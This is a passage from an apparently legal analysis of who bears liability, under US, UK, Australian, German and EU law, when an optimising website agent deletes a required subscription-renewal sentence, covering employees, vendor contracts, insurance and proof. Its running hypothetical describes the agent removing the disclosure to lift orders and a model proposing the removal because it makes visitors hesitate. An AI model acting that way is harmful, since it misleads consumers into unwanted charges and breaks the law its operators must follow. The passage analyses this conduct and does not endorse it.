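The two executives testified that they had not meant to break the law, but the judge gave this little weight because both had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. They also argued that several teams shared control of Prime. He answered that the FTC did not have to show that anyone had sole authority. Finally, they argued that the sign-up pages predated their time in charge, but he found no precedent for excusing someone who controls an unlawful scheme for years merely because someone else started it. A manager who inherits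 an optimising agent would therefore gain little by arguing that she did not choose its settings.

The third executive, Russell Grandinetti, had a better defence. The Prime organisation did not report directly to him until 2021, and his role covered about 30,000 people. But Amazon had required him to attend a 2019 meeting about a document which reported that customers joined Prime "without knowing they did". The judge left his liability to the jury.

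The jury never reached a verdict because the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), Lindsay and Ghani owed no money but had to comply with the consent order for three years. The FTC dropped Grandinetti from the case, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

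Two executives lost on personal liability but paid nothing, and their company could easily afford the settlement. If the merchant is bankrupt, the FTC has more reason to insist on money from individuals.

### Officers and other employees in the UK

In the UK, an employee can be guilty of the merchant's offence herself. Under section 239 of the 2024 Act, in *Part 4 Consumer rights and disputes*, a person is also guilty if a trader's offence is due to her act or omission, even if she is not a trader and even if nobody prosecutes the merchant. The section does not require proof that she was careless. Its wording could cover a junior employee who left the renewal sentence unlocked. She also seems to have the due-diligence defence, but she would have to prove it.

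A director, manager, secretary or similar officer of the company is also guilty if the company's offence happened with her consent or connivance, or is attributable to her neglect. Connivance roughly means knowing about something and letting it continue.

Many people with the job title "marketing manager" would not be a "manager" in the legal sense. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal overturned the fire-safety convictions of a bookshop's assistant general manager because similar wording covered only people with real authority over company policy.

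Oddly, a prosecutor must show at least neglect to convict a director as an officer, but the section has no such requirement for a junior employee whose act caused the offence. Prosecutors also consider whether a case is in the public interest, and would probably not charge someone who had merely accepted a default setting.

The rule for civil penalties is more lenient. Under section 219, in *Part 3 Enforcement of consumer protection law*, an individual is an accessory only if she has a "special relationship" with the company and consented to the breach or connived in it, so neglect is not enough. An earlier version of the rule, in the Enterprise Act's *Part 8 Enforcement of certain consumer legislation*, limited special relationships to people who controlled the company and to its directors, managers and similar officers.

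An accessory can be fined up to £300,000, according to Travers Smith's *When can directors and managers be fined*. The law firm knew of no CMA guidance on when the regulator would seek one of these fines. It expected the CMA to consider one after an egregious breach, if there was strong evidence that the manager knew the conduct was very likely to be a serious breach or did not appear to care. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a court order against an accessory also forbids them to engage in the same practice at another business.

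Blaming a manager helped Tesco in 1971, but a new statute may make this harder when the manager is senior. Since 29 June 2026, a company can be criminally liable for any type of offence committed by a senior manager, as Willkie explains in *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The definition of a senior manager quoted in Penningtons' *Corporate criminal liability* covers people with a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. The manager of one Tesco store among hundreds would probably not qualify, but the head of growth at a small online merchant might if website sales are most of the business.

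In that case, the employee's offence under section 239 could become the merchant's offence too, even where the due-diligence defence would otherwise protect the merchant. Courts have not yet decided how the two statutes interact.

### What an accessory must know in Australia

The High Court of Australia set a stricter test of knowledge in *Yorke v Lucas* (1985). Lucas was the managing director of an agency that gave the buyers of a shop a false turnover figure. The seller had supplied the figure, and Lucas believed it. The agency was liable for misleading conduct even though it had acted honestly, but Lucas was not liable as an accessory. An accessory must actually know the essential facts of the breach.

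An accessory must know the relevant facts but does not have to know that they break the law. An employee who does not know that the renewal sentence is missing is therefore not liable as an accessory. If she knows that it is missing and that the plan renews, thinking the sentence was optional would not excuse her. The American test is broader because reckless indifference is enough.

*Yorke* concerns people involved in someone else's breach. In *Houghton v Arms* (2006), a case about two employees of a web-design company, the High Court held that an employee who makes a misleading statement can be liable in her own right, even if she doesn't know it is false. Switching on software that later edits a page is quite different from making a statement, though a claimant could argue that an employee who approved the shorter page had adopted its contents.

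### Whether the employer can recover its loss

In theory, English law gives an employer a strong claim against a careless employee. Martin Lister, a lorry driver, reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won damages from the company, whose insurer paid them and then sued the son in the company's name. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held by three to two that the son had broken an implied promise in his contract to take reasonable care and had to cover the loss.

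The result was unpopular, and British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded with someone or acted wilfully. That agreement is not law and does not bind employers, so a UK merchant could still sue a careless marketer for the £107,640 it refunded to customers. Suing would seldom be worth the trouble, because few marketers could pay, and the marketer would point out in open court that nobody had told her which sentences the law required.

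California starts from the opposite position. Under section 2802 of its Labor Code, an employer must cover the losses an employee necessarily incurs as a direct result of doing her job or obeying directions. This applies even if the directions were unlawful, unless she believed at the time that they were. She cannot waive this right. Section 2865 makes an employee liable to her employer for a "culpable degree of negligence", which suggests something worse than an ordinary slip.

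German labour courts divide the loss according to the employee's degree of fault. She pays nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence. For gross negligence she usually pays everything, although a court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to her salary. She bears the whole loss if she caused it intentionally. If an outsider sues her directly, she can require her employer to cover any part of the claim that exceeds her share under these rules.

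Suppose a German court found ordinary negligence and initially assigned the marketer a quarter of the €107,640. Her share would be €26,910, or nearly nine months' salary at €3,000 a month. The court would probably settle on much less, because pay is one of the factors it considers.

An employer can also discipline or dismiss an employee who is not legally liable to anyone. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any lawful reason, while a British employee who qualifies for protection can challenge an unfair dismissal. Neither discipline nor dismissal affects the buyer's claim, and a dismissal does not prove that the employee broke the law. A merchant that dismisses the employee soon after a regulator makes contact may also lose the witness who best understands the agent's settings.

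### A marketer, a head of growth and a contractor

A junior marketer installs the agent and accepts the vendor's default of unattended publishing. She does not know that the law requires the renewal sentence, and she never sees the page without it. The FTC could argue that she took part directly, but it would struggle to prove the knowledge required to get refunds from her. A civil penalty is even less likely because the penalty rule allows a defence of mistake about the law, as the US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted in the Amazon case.

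In the UK, the employee faces some theoretical risk of prosecution under section 239 even though she is not an officer. In California, her employer would have a weak claim against her. A German court might well find her negligence slight, particularly if the vendor recommended the default and nobody had trained her.

The head of growth faces a much greater risk of personal liability. She can pause the agent, and she receives an alert that the renewal sentence is missing. She reads it, sees that orders are up by 15%, and does nothing. This is close to the evidence against Lindsay and Ghani, and she could hardly deny that she knew about the missing sentence or had the authority to stop the agent. If the alert arrived during the free trials, before the merchant had charged anyone, she could have prevented every charge. A court might therefore hold her liable, together with the merchant, for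 the full $107,640 of first-month refunds.

In the UK, her inaction looks like connivance, so if she has enough authority to count as an officer, she risks both prosecution and a civil fine. In Australia, she meets the requirement of knowing the essential facts. A German court could treat her ignoring the alert as gross negligence and make her bear most or all of the merchant's loss.

Her case would be stronger if the alert was one of 60 notifications that morning and she never opened it. The FTC would have to show that she was reckless or had deliberately avoided the truth, and one unread message is weak evidence of either. Ten unread messages about the same sentence would be harder for her to explain. If she had reported the alert and the chief executive told her to leave the page alone, section 2802 might require a California merchant to cover her losses, unless she believed the instruction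 was unlawful. The chief executive would also be an obvious target for the FTC.

An outside contractor who sets up the agent has less protection than either employee. The FTC's test applies to anyone who took part with the necessary knowledge, employee or not. In the UK, a contractor who runs the agent on the merchant's behalf could, like a vendor, count as a trader and be directly responsible for the breach, so a regulator would not need to show that he was an accessory. The definition of a trader is broad enough to cover some employees too, although a regulator would normally pursue the company.

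The contractor also lacks the employee's protection against the merchant. Section 2802 covers only employees, and the German scale generally does too. If he charged $1,500 for the work, a claim for $107,640 would be about 72 times his fee. Apart from the wording of his contract, his best protection is a written handover stating that the agent can edit every sentence and that the merchant must decide what to lock. If the merchant then changes the password and leaves the settings as they are, it is hard to argue that the contractor still controls the page. A contractor who works under the merchant's daily direction may legally be an employee in California, whatever the contract calls him, and section 2802 would then protect him.

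### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person barely controlled. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying the plane by hand in those conditions.

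The junior marketer fits this description. The vendor chose the default, her manager set the sales target, and a model proposed the deletion. But the settings log records her name and when she clicked, so she is the easiest person to blame. An employee who approves 40 variants a month on a screen that hides the deleted words is in a similar position, and the merchant may describe her as its "human oversight".

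The opposing view is that someone with real authority over the settings should answer for them personally. Otherwise a manager can collect a bonus for higher sales while the company pays for the breach. The magistrate in *Amy Travel* made a similar point about people who benefit from fraud and then say they took no direct part. Judge Chun's answer on shared control also supports this view, since almost every decision in a large company involves several teams, and no executive would be liable if each could blame the others.

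Elish's warning does not help the head of growth, who could have stopped the agent and knew why she should. The American rule distinguishes her from the junior marketer fairly well, at least for monetary liability, because it depends on knowledge as well as participation. Section 239 distinguishes them less well, and a merchant's internal disciplinary process may not distinguish them at all.

A merchant can reduce the problem by giving responsibility for the agent to someone who can pause it, lock text and refuse a sales target that depends on unattended publishing. If the merchant names the junior marketer as the agent's "owner" but she needs permission to switch it off, whoever gives that permission still has the authority.

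## How contracts and insurance divide the loss between merchant and vendor

Once the merchant in the $39 example has refunded its buyers, it will want the vendor to share the cost. Whether the vendor has to depends mostly on their contract. Vendors' standard terms tend to leave the merchant responsible for checking what the agent publishes, and a typical cap on the vendor's liability is a year's fees. Insurance may not cover much of the remaining loss.

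### Who the contract binds

A contract between the merchant and the vendor cannot reduce a buyer's refund, because the buyer never agreed to it, and it does not stop a regulator from enforcing consumer law. A UK merchant is answerable to the Competition and Markets Authority even for an agent that someone else supplied, so *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cripps, recommends testing the agent before buying it and negotiating contractual protection.

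Some vendors write terms that claim to limit liability even to people outside the contract. Optimizely's *Software Service General Terms & Conditions* (2026) caps each party's liability to the other "or to any other person or entity". Those terms do not bind a merchant's subscriber who never agreed to them. They also disclaim any agency relationship between the companies, but an EU authority could still find that a vendor acted on a merchant's behalf.

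The contract between the two companies, however, can shift the loss from the merchant to the vendor. If it contains a full indemnity, the vendor may have to pay for every refund, even if no buyer or regulator accused it of wrongdoing.

### Who has to check the page

Optimizely's *Product Use Terms* (2026) for its agent platform, Opal, make the customer solely responsible for validating the agents' responses, configuring automated decisions and "meeting applicable regulatory obligations". Optimizely supplies its own agents "as is", apart from the express warranties in its general terms.

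A separate section on "Customer Agents" is much harsher. Everything these agents do counts as the customer's act under the contract, even if the customer did not authorise or foresee it. The customer may not argue in its defence that the agent acted "autonomously, in error, by hallucination, or without Customer's instruction". This clause restricts only the customer, whereas California's ban on the autonomy defence applies to both developers and users.

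Two sections of Optimizely's contract could apply to an agent that Optimizely built and the merchant only set up. Optimizely could argue that the agent falls under the section on Customer Agents, which removes all warranties, because a Customer Agent includes any agent that the customer "configures, deploys, instructs". The merchant could reply that a separate section covers Optimizely's own agents and preserves the warranties. The merchant's reading seems better, because almost every customer configures the agents it uses, so under Optimizely's reading the separate section would cover very few agents.

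Optimizely's *Agent Platform Appropriate Use Policy* (2026) also makes the customer responsible for deciding whether its use of the platform is legal "in each relevant jurisdiction". The policy requires a person at the customer to review the output of Customer Agents before anyone uses it.

Adobe's terms have a similar result. The *PSLT* (2026), the licensing terms for its marketing tool Journey Optimizer, makes the customer solely responsible for configuring agents and setting their permissions, and treats an agent's actions as "Outputs". Adobe's general terms for generative AI (Adobe, 2026) make the customer solely responsible for using outputs lawfully. Deleting a sentence would therefore be an output, and the merchant would have to ensure that the page could legally be published without it. The clause on agents also appears in the *PSLT* (2026) for another Adobe product, CX Enterprise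 Coworker.

Two other vendors take the same approach. Cognition sells a coding agent that a merchant could use to edit its website. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* disclaims liability for the consequences of a customer's "acceptance of or failure to review Output". VWO, a split-testing service that can write website text with AI, tells users in its *Responsible AI Policy*, "You decide when and how to use these AI features".

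These clauses make sense for software that recommends a change and waits for a person to accept it, but they fit unattended publishing badly because the merchant is paying for the agent to work without review. In *Automated Website Optimization*, Keak's chief executive, Fabrice (2026), lists quality checks and stakeholder approvals among the delays in manual testing, and writes that an automated system "handles all of this in the background". He advises customers to define what the AI can and cannot change, but also suggests loosening conservative limits after a month or two.

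If a vendor advertised an agent this way but its contract required human review of every page, the merchant could argue that the advertising misled it. The vendor would reply that the merchant had agreed to the written terms, and might point to a clause saying those terms are the entire agreement. Such a clause does not always defeat a claim for misrepresentation, but the merchant would have a much easier case if the promise appeared in the contract.

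### $6,000 against $107,640

Suppose the merchant pays $500 a month for the agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. The merchant refunds its customers the first month's charges, which total $107,640. Even if it wins its claim against the vendor, it recovers at most $6,000, or 5.6% of the refunds, and bears the remaining $101,640, not counting any penalty.

Later refunds increase the merchant's unrecovered loss because Optimizely's cap applies to all events in a 12-month period combined. If the merchant had charged all 2,760 buyers for three months, it would owe $322,920 in refunds and could still recover only $6,000.

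Cheaper software usually means a lower cap. Fabrice recommends looking for starter plans under $50 a month, or less than $600 a year. A larger customer's cap is higher, but still too low to cover the loss. Wingify's *Order Form* shows that the UK's business department paid the company, which makes VWO, £19,990 for a year of split testing on up to 1.2 million visitors. A cap equal to that fee would cover about 19% of £107,640 in refunds.

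The merchant may recover less than the capped amount. Optimizely warrants that its service will substantially match its documentation and that it will use reasonable skill and care. But if it breaches this warranty, the customer's only remedy is to have the fault corrected or, if Optimizely fails to correct it, to cancel and receive a refund of unused prepaid fees. A merchant that had paid $6,000 for the year and cancelled with five months left would receive $2,500.

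Each party also warrants that it complies with the laws that apply to it, and the fix-or-refund clause does not cover this second warranty. If an EU authority found that the vendor was itself a trader and had broken consumer law, the merchant could claim damages for breach of this warranty, up to the cap. The vendor would answer that it had promised only to operate its software lawfully, and that the merchant was responsible for the page.

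The merchant also has to prove its loss, which is less than the amount it refunded. It cannot easily claim the $14,040 from orders it would not have received if the sentence had been on the page. Any buyers who subscribe again from the corrected page reduce the loss further.

On this calculation, the remaining $93,600 is income from sales that the merchant would otherwise have kept. Optimizely's terms exclude "loss of goodwill or business profits" as well as indirect losses, so the merchant would have to present its claim as a direct cost of refunding customers, while the vendor would call it lost profit.

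Under Optimizely's contract, neither party indemnifies the other for an ordinary consumer-law claim, such as one over a missing renewal sentence. Optimizely promises to defend its customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property rights. In return, customers indemnify it against certain claims, including some about personal data.

One exception to the cap could hurt the merchant. Optimizely does not cap damages resulting from a customer's "unauthorized use" of its service, and its terms forbid unlawful use. If the deletion led a regulator to investigate the vendor, the vendor could argue that the merchant's unlawful page was an unauthorised use and claim its own legal costs from the merchant without limit. This argument is doubtful because a paying subscriber was authorised to use the service, but a merchant could ask the vendor to agree in writing not to make it.

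A liability cap makes commercial sense. If a vendor's agent caused the same loss at 50 merchants, first-month refunds would total $5,382,000, while the vendor would collect only $300,000 a year in fees from those merchants. A small vendor with unlimited liability could fail after one bad update, and the merchants would still recover little.

### Whether the cap would survive in court

In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject some unreasonable terms between businesses. It covers both a supplier's written standard terms and clauses that limit liability for negligence. The supplier has to prove that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the term caps liability, the court considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have obtained insurance.

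In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a customer defeated a contractual cap on its supplier's liability. The supplier's software overstated the local population by nearly 3,000 people, so the council set its local tax too low. The trial judge put the council's loss at about £1.3 million, but the contract capped liability at £100,000. He found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance and had not justified such a low figure. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages but agreed that the cap was unreasonable.

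Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the same court upheld a software supplier's cap equal to the contract price. Both companies were experienced, had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the deal. A small merchant that accepted a vendor's terms with one click is in a position closer to the council's. But the vendor could point to its low price and to competitors with different terms, so the outcome would be uncertain. The fix-or-refund clause seems more open to challenge than the cap, since it could leave the merchant with almost nothing after a serious failure.

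Under section 27 of the 1977 Act, the main controls do not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. Without that choice, the law of the supplier's home country often governs a contract for services. Optimizely's contracts with UK customers choose English law, so whether the controls apply could depend on which company in the group signed the order and where it is based. A UK merchant buying from an American vendor might be able to sue in London under English law but have no right to challenge the cap as unreasonable.

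Gross negligence can also lift a liability cap. Under Optimizely's terms, gross negligence and wilful misconduct lift the cap only if they cause death or bodily injury, so this exception does not help a merchant whose loss is refunded subscriptions. The law governing the contract, which depends on the customer's location, may lift the cap in more cases.

New York law governs Optimizely's contracts with American customers. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), a dispatcher at an alarm company ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper after misunderstanding a telephone call. New York's highest court held that a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence or limit damages for it to a nominal sum. It described gross negligence as recklessness that comes close to intentional wrongdoing. A vendor that ignored 30 complaints about deleted renewal terms might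 meet that description, but a single programming error probably would not. The merchant would also have to persuade the court that a $6,000 limit was nominal.

German law governs the contracts with customers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. German courts generally do not allow standard terms to limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. They also tend to strike out an excessive clause completely instead of reducing it to what the law permits. A merchant in Berlin could therefore have a better claim than one in Boston, even if their contracts are worded almost identically.

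### Editing text that the merchant had locked

If the merchant never locked the renewal sentence, the agent did what its settings allowed, and the merchant has only a weak claim that the vendor broke the contract. But if the merchant did lock the sentence and the vendor's documentation promises that the agent cannot change locked text, the deletion breaches the warranty that the service will match the documentation.

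The merchant should read the vendor's documentation closely before relying on it, because its definitions may not be contractually binding. Optimizely, for example, treats the definitions in its documentation as illustrative only. If a help page defines "locked" as "cannot be edited, moved or hidden" and the agent moves a locked sentence to the foot of the page, the merchant may have trouble holding the vendor to that definition.

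Breaking the agreed permissions does not automatically remove the cap, since caps exist to limit liability for breaches. Whether the cap applies depends largely on how its exceptions are worded. In *Triple Point Technology v PTT* (2021), a software supplier's cap did not apply to "negligence", and the UK Supreme Court held that this exception covered a careless breach of the contract itself. If the vendor's contract has the same exception, a merchant that proves the vendor carelessly released a faulty lock could recover far more than $6,000.

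### Whether the vendor can pay the fine

Courts are more reluctant to let a business pass on a penalty than a refund, because the penalty is meant to punish that business. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), a supermarket chain that had admitted breaking competition law sued former directors and employees to recover the resulting penalty. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the law had imposed the penalty on the company itself.

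A merchant fined by the CMA has a better argument for recovering the fine from its vendor if nobody at the merchant was at fault. In *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), a motorist who had innocently driven without insurance recovered his fine from the broker whose negligence had left him uninsured. A merchant that locked the required text and tested the lock is in a similar position if the lock fails, unlike one that left everything unlocked. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court adopted a more flexible approach to claims based on illegal conduct, so older cases are only a rough guide.

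An American merchant would find it especially hard to pass on a civil penalty under ROSCA. To obtain the penalty, the FTC has to prove a degree of knowledge, and a merchant that knew about the breach can hardly ask a court to move the punishment to its vendor. An indemnity for refunds, legal costs and the cost of contacting customers is more likely to be enforceable. A merchant should list these items separately from fines in the contract, so that a court can still enforce them if it rejects the indemnity for fines.

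### Dividing the loss when no clause decides it

If the contract does not cover the problem, or there is no effective contract, the law may divide the loss according to fault. Suppose a court finds the merchant 70% responsible for never checking the page and the vendor 30% responsible for shipping a faulty lock. If both are liable to the buyers for the $107,640, the merchant bears $75,348 and the vendor $32,292.

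This kind of claim, called contribution, normally requires both companies to be liable to the same person for the same damage. Under the UK's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court decides what share is just and equitable. But a buyer usually has no negligence claim against the vendor for a purely financial loss, and if the vendor is not liable to the buyer, the merchant cannot obtain contribution from it.

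The merchant would then have to sue for breach of contract. In some contract cases, an English court can reduce the merchant's damages if the merchant was also careless, mainly when the vendor's contractual duty was the same as its duty under the law of negligence. If the vendor instead promised that the lock would always work, the merchant may recover its full loss even if it was careless, subject to any cap. An absolute promise about locked text therefore protects the merchant better than a promise to take reasonable care.

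American state law varies, but California allows defendants to divide some losses according to fault, and its ban on the autonomy defence does not stop them from arguing for such a division, according to Public.Law. In 1981 the US Supreme Court twice refused to create rights to contribution under federal employment and antitrust statutes that did not provide them. ROSCA does not provide such a right either, so a merchant that pays refunds to settle an FTC case will probably need a claim under state law or its contract.

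A contract can also exclude or cap contribution. If the $6,000 cap covers every kind of claim between the companies, the vendor's 30% share falls from $32,292 to $6,000, and the merchant bears the difference.

### What insurance might cover

General liability insurance, the policy most businesses have, pays for bodily injury, damage to property and certain advertising offences such as defamation. A $39 charge that a subscriber didn't want is none of these. The policy is more likely to pay if an agent deletes "Contains peanuts" and a customer with an allergy is injured.

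Errors-and-omissions insurance, known in the UK as professional indemnity insurance, covers financial losses caused by mistakes in a company's services. The vendor's policy could pay the merchant's claim, but the insurer would owe no more than the vendor does, so the $6,000 cap limits the insurer's payment too. A merchant may have a similar policy, though many such policies exclude claims about unfair trade practices. Cyber insurance often covers regulatory investigations, but usually only after a data breach. Directors' and officers' insurance might pay for the head of growth's lawyer if the policy counts her as an insured person.

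Even a broad policy may not pay for refunds. In *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court explained that a business cannot insure against having to return money it acquired wrongfully. Under section 533.5 of the state's Insurance Code, when public prosecutors sue under the unfair competition and false advertising laws, an insurer cannot cover fines, penalties or restitution and has no duty to defend the business. In most other cases, the merchant's best hope is that the policy will cover its legal costs.

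Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions could remove cover in the peanut example, but they would make little difference to the $39 subscription, which general liability policies did not cover anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of policy, including errors-and-omissions and directors' and officers' cover. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI, so it could leave the merchant without cover even for its legal costs.

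Other insurers see the same risk as a business opportunity. In 2025 Armilla, an AI insurance company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched the same year to insure AI agents and introduced a standard for auditing them.

Insurance that pays when an agent underperforms may not cover an optimising agent that deletes required text. In the $39 example, the agent raised orders by 15%, so it performed very well by the merchant's own measure. A policy that compares the conversion rate with a promised figure would pay nothing. To help here, the policy would have to count publishing a page without the required text as a failure, and the legal limits on insuring refunds and fines would still apply.

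A business must also describe its risks fairly when it buys insurance in the UK. If a merchant does not mention that an agent can publish sales pages without approval, the insurer may reduce or refuse payment. The merchant should ask about AI exclusions at the same time, because an insurer can add one at renewal.

### Clauses worth negotiating

The most useful clause would require the vendor to preserve text that the merchant has locked. It should cover deleting, moving, shrinking, hiding, summarising and mistranslating the text, and apply to new pages. It should also make the vendor responsible for breaches caused by a software update. The merchant would still have to identify the required text.

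That promise is worth little without a higher cap for refunds and regulatory costs. A separate limit of $150,000 would cover the first month's refunds in the example, but not the second month's. Whether a vendor can afford that limit depends on how often its agent fails. Suppose it has 2,000 customers who each pay $500 a month, for monthly revenue of $1 million, and its agent causes 20 deletions a month as costly as this one. Covering the first month's refunds in every case would cost $2,152,800 a month, more than twice its revenue. If a better lock reduced this to one deletion a month, the cost would fall to about $54 per customer per month, so a vendor that refuses a higher cap at any price may doubt that its lock works.

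The merchant should also have access to the agent's logs, including the old and new versions of each page, and keep that access after the contract ends. Optimizely normally keeps customer data available for 30 days after a subscription ends and deletes it within another 35 days. That period could be too short for a merchant whose first complaint arrives after a consumer has had a free trial and several monthly charges.

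Finally, the vendor should have to report faults promptly. On a page with 92 orders a day, each day's delay adds orders worth $3,588 in first-month charges, or $25,116 over a week. Optimizely already promises to notify customers within 24 hours of a confirmed security incident. A merchant could reasonably ask for the same deadline when the vendor learns, even from another customer, that a lock has failed.

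The merchant should make sure that these clauses survive renewal. When a subscription renews, Optimizely applies the current version of its product terms in place of the old one, even if the earlier order provided otherwise. A merchant that negotiated a special rule on locked text could therefore lose it at renewal.

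## Proving what the page said on the day of purchase

Before anyone can refund a buyer or divide the loss, they have to know which page she saw. That is easy if the website changes twice a year, but an optimising agent may change the page several times a week and show different versions to different people at the same time. It can combine three headlines, three button labels and three layouts into 27 different pages. Few buyers take a screenshot before they order, and by the time one complains about her first charge, the merchant may have only the current version.

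In the split test in the $39 example, 400 people ordered from the page with the renewal sentence and 460 from the page without it. If nobody recorded which page each buyer saw, a buyer from that period can show only a 53% chance that her page lacked the sentence. A civil claimant usually has to show that her version is more likely than not. A 53% chance numerically meets that standard, but courts are reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone. If the agent had tested two pages with the sentence and one without, the chance would have been about 37%. The buyer can add that she doesn't remember a renewal sentence, but an honest buyer who scrolled past it might say the same.

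### Willis on deception that nobody intended

In *Deception by Design* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2020), Willis argues that this kind of uncertainty could put deceptive selling beyond the reach of the law. Businesses let algorithms design their advertisements, sales pages and cancellation processes, and program them to maximise profit. When deceiving customers is profitable, an algorithm that considers only profit will "inevitably engage in deception".

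An autonomous agent can delete required text without anyone at the business intending it. Most American deception laws don't require proof of intent, but Willis notes that evidence of intent is often powerful in practice. An email in which a manager proposes hiding the price can settle a case, but there is no such email when an algorithm hides the price on its own.

The usual methods of proof also rely on having one fixed advertisement to examine. A judge or expert asks whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer, or researchers show it to test subjects, ideally in a randomised experiment. If an algorithm aimed a page at a narrow group of people at a particular moment, the researchers can't find matching subjects or recreate that moment. A business may also have thousands of versions of a page, making it impractical to test even a representative sample. Willis concludes that the technology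 "threatens to immunize" deception.

"Inevitably" is right only if the algorithm can try the deceptive version. A lock on the required text prevents that, and Willis herself discusses constraining the algorithm's goal and limiting what it controls.

Her argument about proof is weaker for required text than for deception in general. A page either contains "Renews at $39 a month until you cancel" or it doesn't, and a computer can search 1,000 saved versions for those words in seconds. Under a rule like the UK's section 230, which applies whether or not the omission affected anyone, nobody needs test subjects to prove a breach. Where the effect on buyers does matter, the merchant has already run a randomised experiment on its real customers, although it measured their orders, not their beliefs. Proof still depends on someone having saved the versions and recorded who saw them.

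Searching for the required words would not catch everything. Tushnet (2017), in *reading list*, reproduces the abstract of an earlier article by Willis, which warns that companies can meticulously follow detailed orders about their websites and still deceive people. An agent could keep the renewal sentence but surround it with a countdown clock and the word "FREE" in enormous type, so a useful record has to show the whole page.

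An agent built on a language model may leave more evidence of intent than a human designer would. When asked for an idea, the model might write, "Remove the renewal notice, because it makes visitors hesitate." This wouldn't prove that anyone at the merchant wanted to deceive buyers, and the stated reason may not be what produced the suggestion. But an employee who read that explanation and approved the change would struggle to claim they didn't understand its effect.

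### Two proposals for judges

Willis suggests two ways courts could adapt existing law. Under the first, if customers bought something while mistaken about an important fact, including whether they had bought anything at all, a court would presume that the business that profited had caused the mistake. The business could rebut the presumption by showing that an independent source was responsible. The second would treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whoever caused it. Under either approach, the enforcer would have to prove what customers believed, but not which page misled them.

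Suppose the FTC surveyed the merchant's buyers and 60% thought that the free trial would simply end. Under the presumption, the merchant would have to show that something else had misled them, such as a false post on social media. Under the second proposal, even that would not help, and the FTC could win without a screenshot of the page.

Some buyers don't read the page. Suppose 35% of the buyers who were shown the renewal sentence held the same false belief. The court would presume that the merchant had misled them too, although it had told them the truth plainly. Willis responds that sales based on confusion undermine consumer protection and fair competition even if the seller did not cause the confusion. This argument has some merit, since a merchant that knows a third of its customers are mistaken can easily email them. But accepting it would require much more of sellers than present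 law does. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes a centuries-old tradition in which sellers must be honest and buyers must look after their own interests.

The proposals would also make it harder for a merchant to know whether it is complying. It can check a page for a required sentence, but it can't easily predict what a survey will find or how many confused buyers a court will tolerate. Dickinson similarly argues that bans on manipulative designs create legal uncertainty and discourage companies from trying new designs. *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (Hurwitz, 2020) recommends that regulators rely on existing consumer law before they adopt broader rules. Relieving the enforcer of the need to prove causation is a large change whoever makes it, though Willis could fairly say that she is asking judges to apply existing law.

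A more practical objection is that the evidence need not be missing. To count the orders for each variant, split-testing software has to record which variant each visitor saw, and the law could require the merchant to keep that record. For required text, a narrower presumption would probably be enough. If the merchant cannot produce the page, the court would assume that the text was missing. This avoids blaming a merchant for customers who ignored a clear sentence, and European law already comes close to this rule.

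### Who has to prove it now

Under Article 6(9) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011), the trader bears the burden of proving that it gave the required information. The UK's 2013 regulations implementing the directive contain a similar rule for civil disputes. Bech Serrat explains in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* that the law on package holidays has the same rule because a traveller may find it too hard to prove that a trader never provided some information.

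A tick box is unlikely to satisfy this burden. The *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* points to *CA Consumer Finance v Bakkaus* (2014), which concerned a consumer credit directive with no rule on the burden of proof. The Court of Justice still held that national law could not make borrowers prove that a lender had failed to inform them, and that a standard clause in which the borrower confirms receiving the information does not reverse the burden. By the same reasoning, a merchant that can show only that a buyer ticked "I have read the renewal terms" would also need evidence of what those terms said and where they appeared.

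The directive's rule covers only information the directive itself requires, such as the total price and the right to withdraw. It does not determine who must prove a misleading omission under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

In the US, the FTC or the buyer normally has to prove that the text was missing. California's renewal law helps by requiring the business to keep verification of the consumer's affirmative consent for at least three years, or for one year after the contract ends, whichever is longer, according to *AB 2863*, the California Assembly's analysis of the bill that introduced the duty. If a buyer signs up in March 2026 and cancels in March 2030, the merchant must keep the verification until March 2031. If she cancels after four months, the merchant must still keep it until March 2029.

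The record-keeping duty does not mention screenshots, so a merchant might store only the fact that a customer clicked "Start free trial" at 14:02. That record proves she clicked, but not what she agreed to. Since California requires consent to an agreement that contains the renewal terms, a sensible merchant would also keep a copy of the page. The law does not expressly shift the burden of proof to the merchant in court, but a merchant with no record of consent has broken the record-keeping rule and has little evidence to dispute the customer's claim.

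### Companies that could not show the screen

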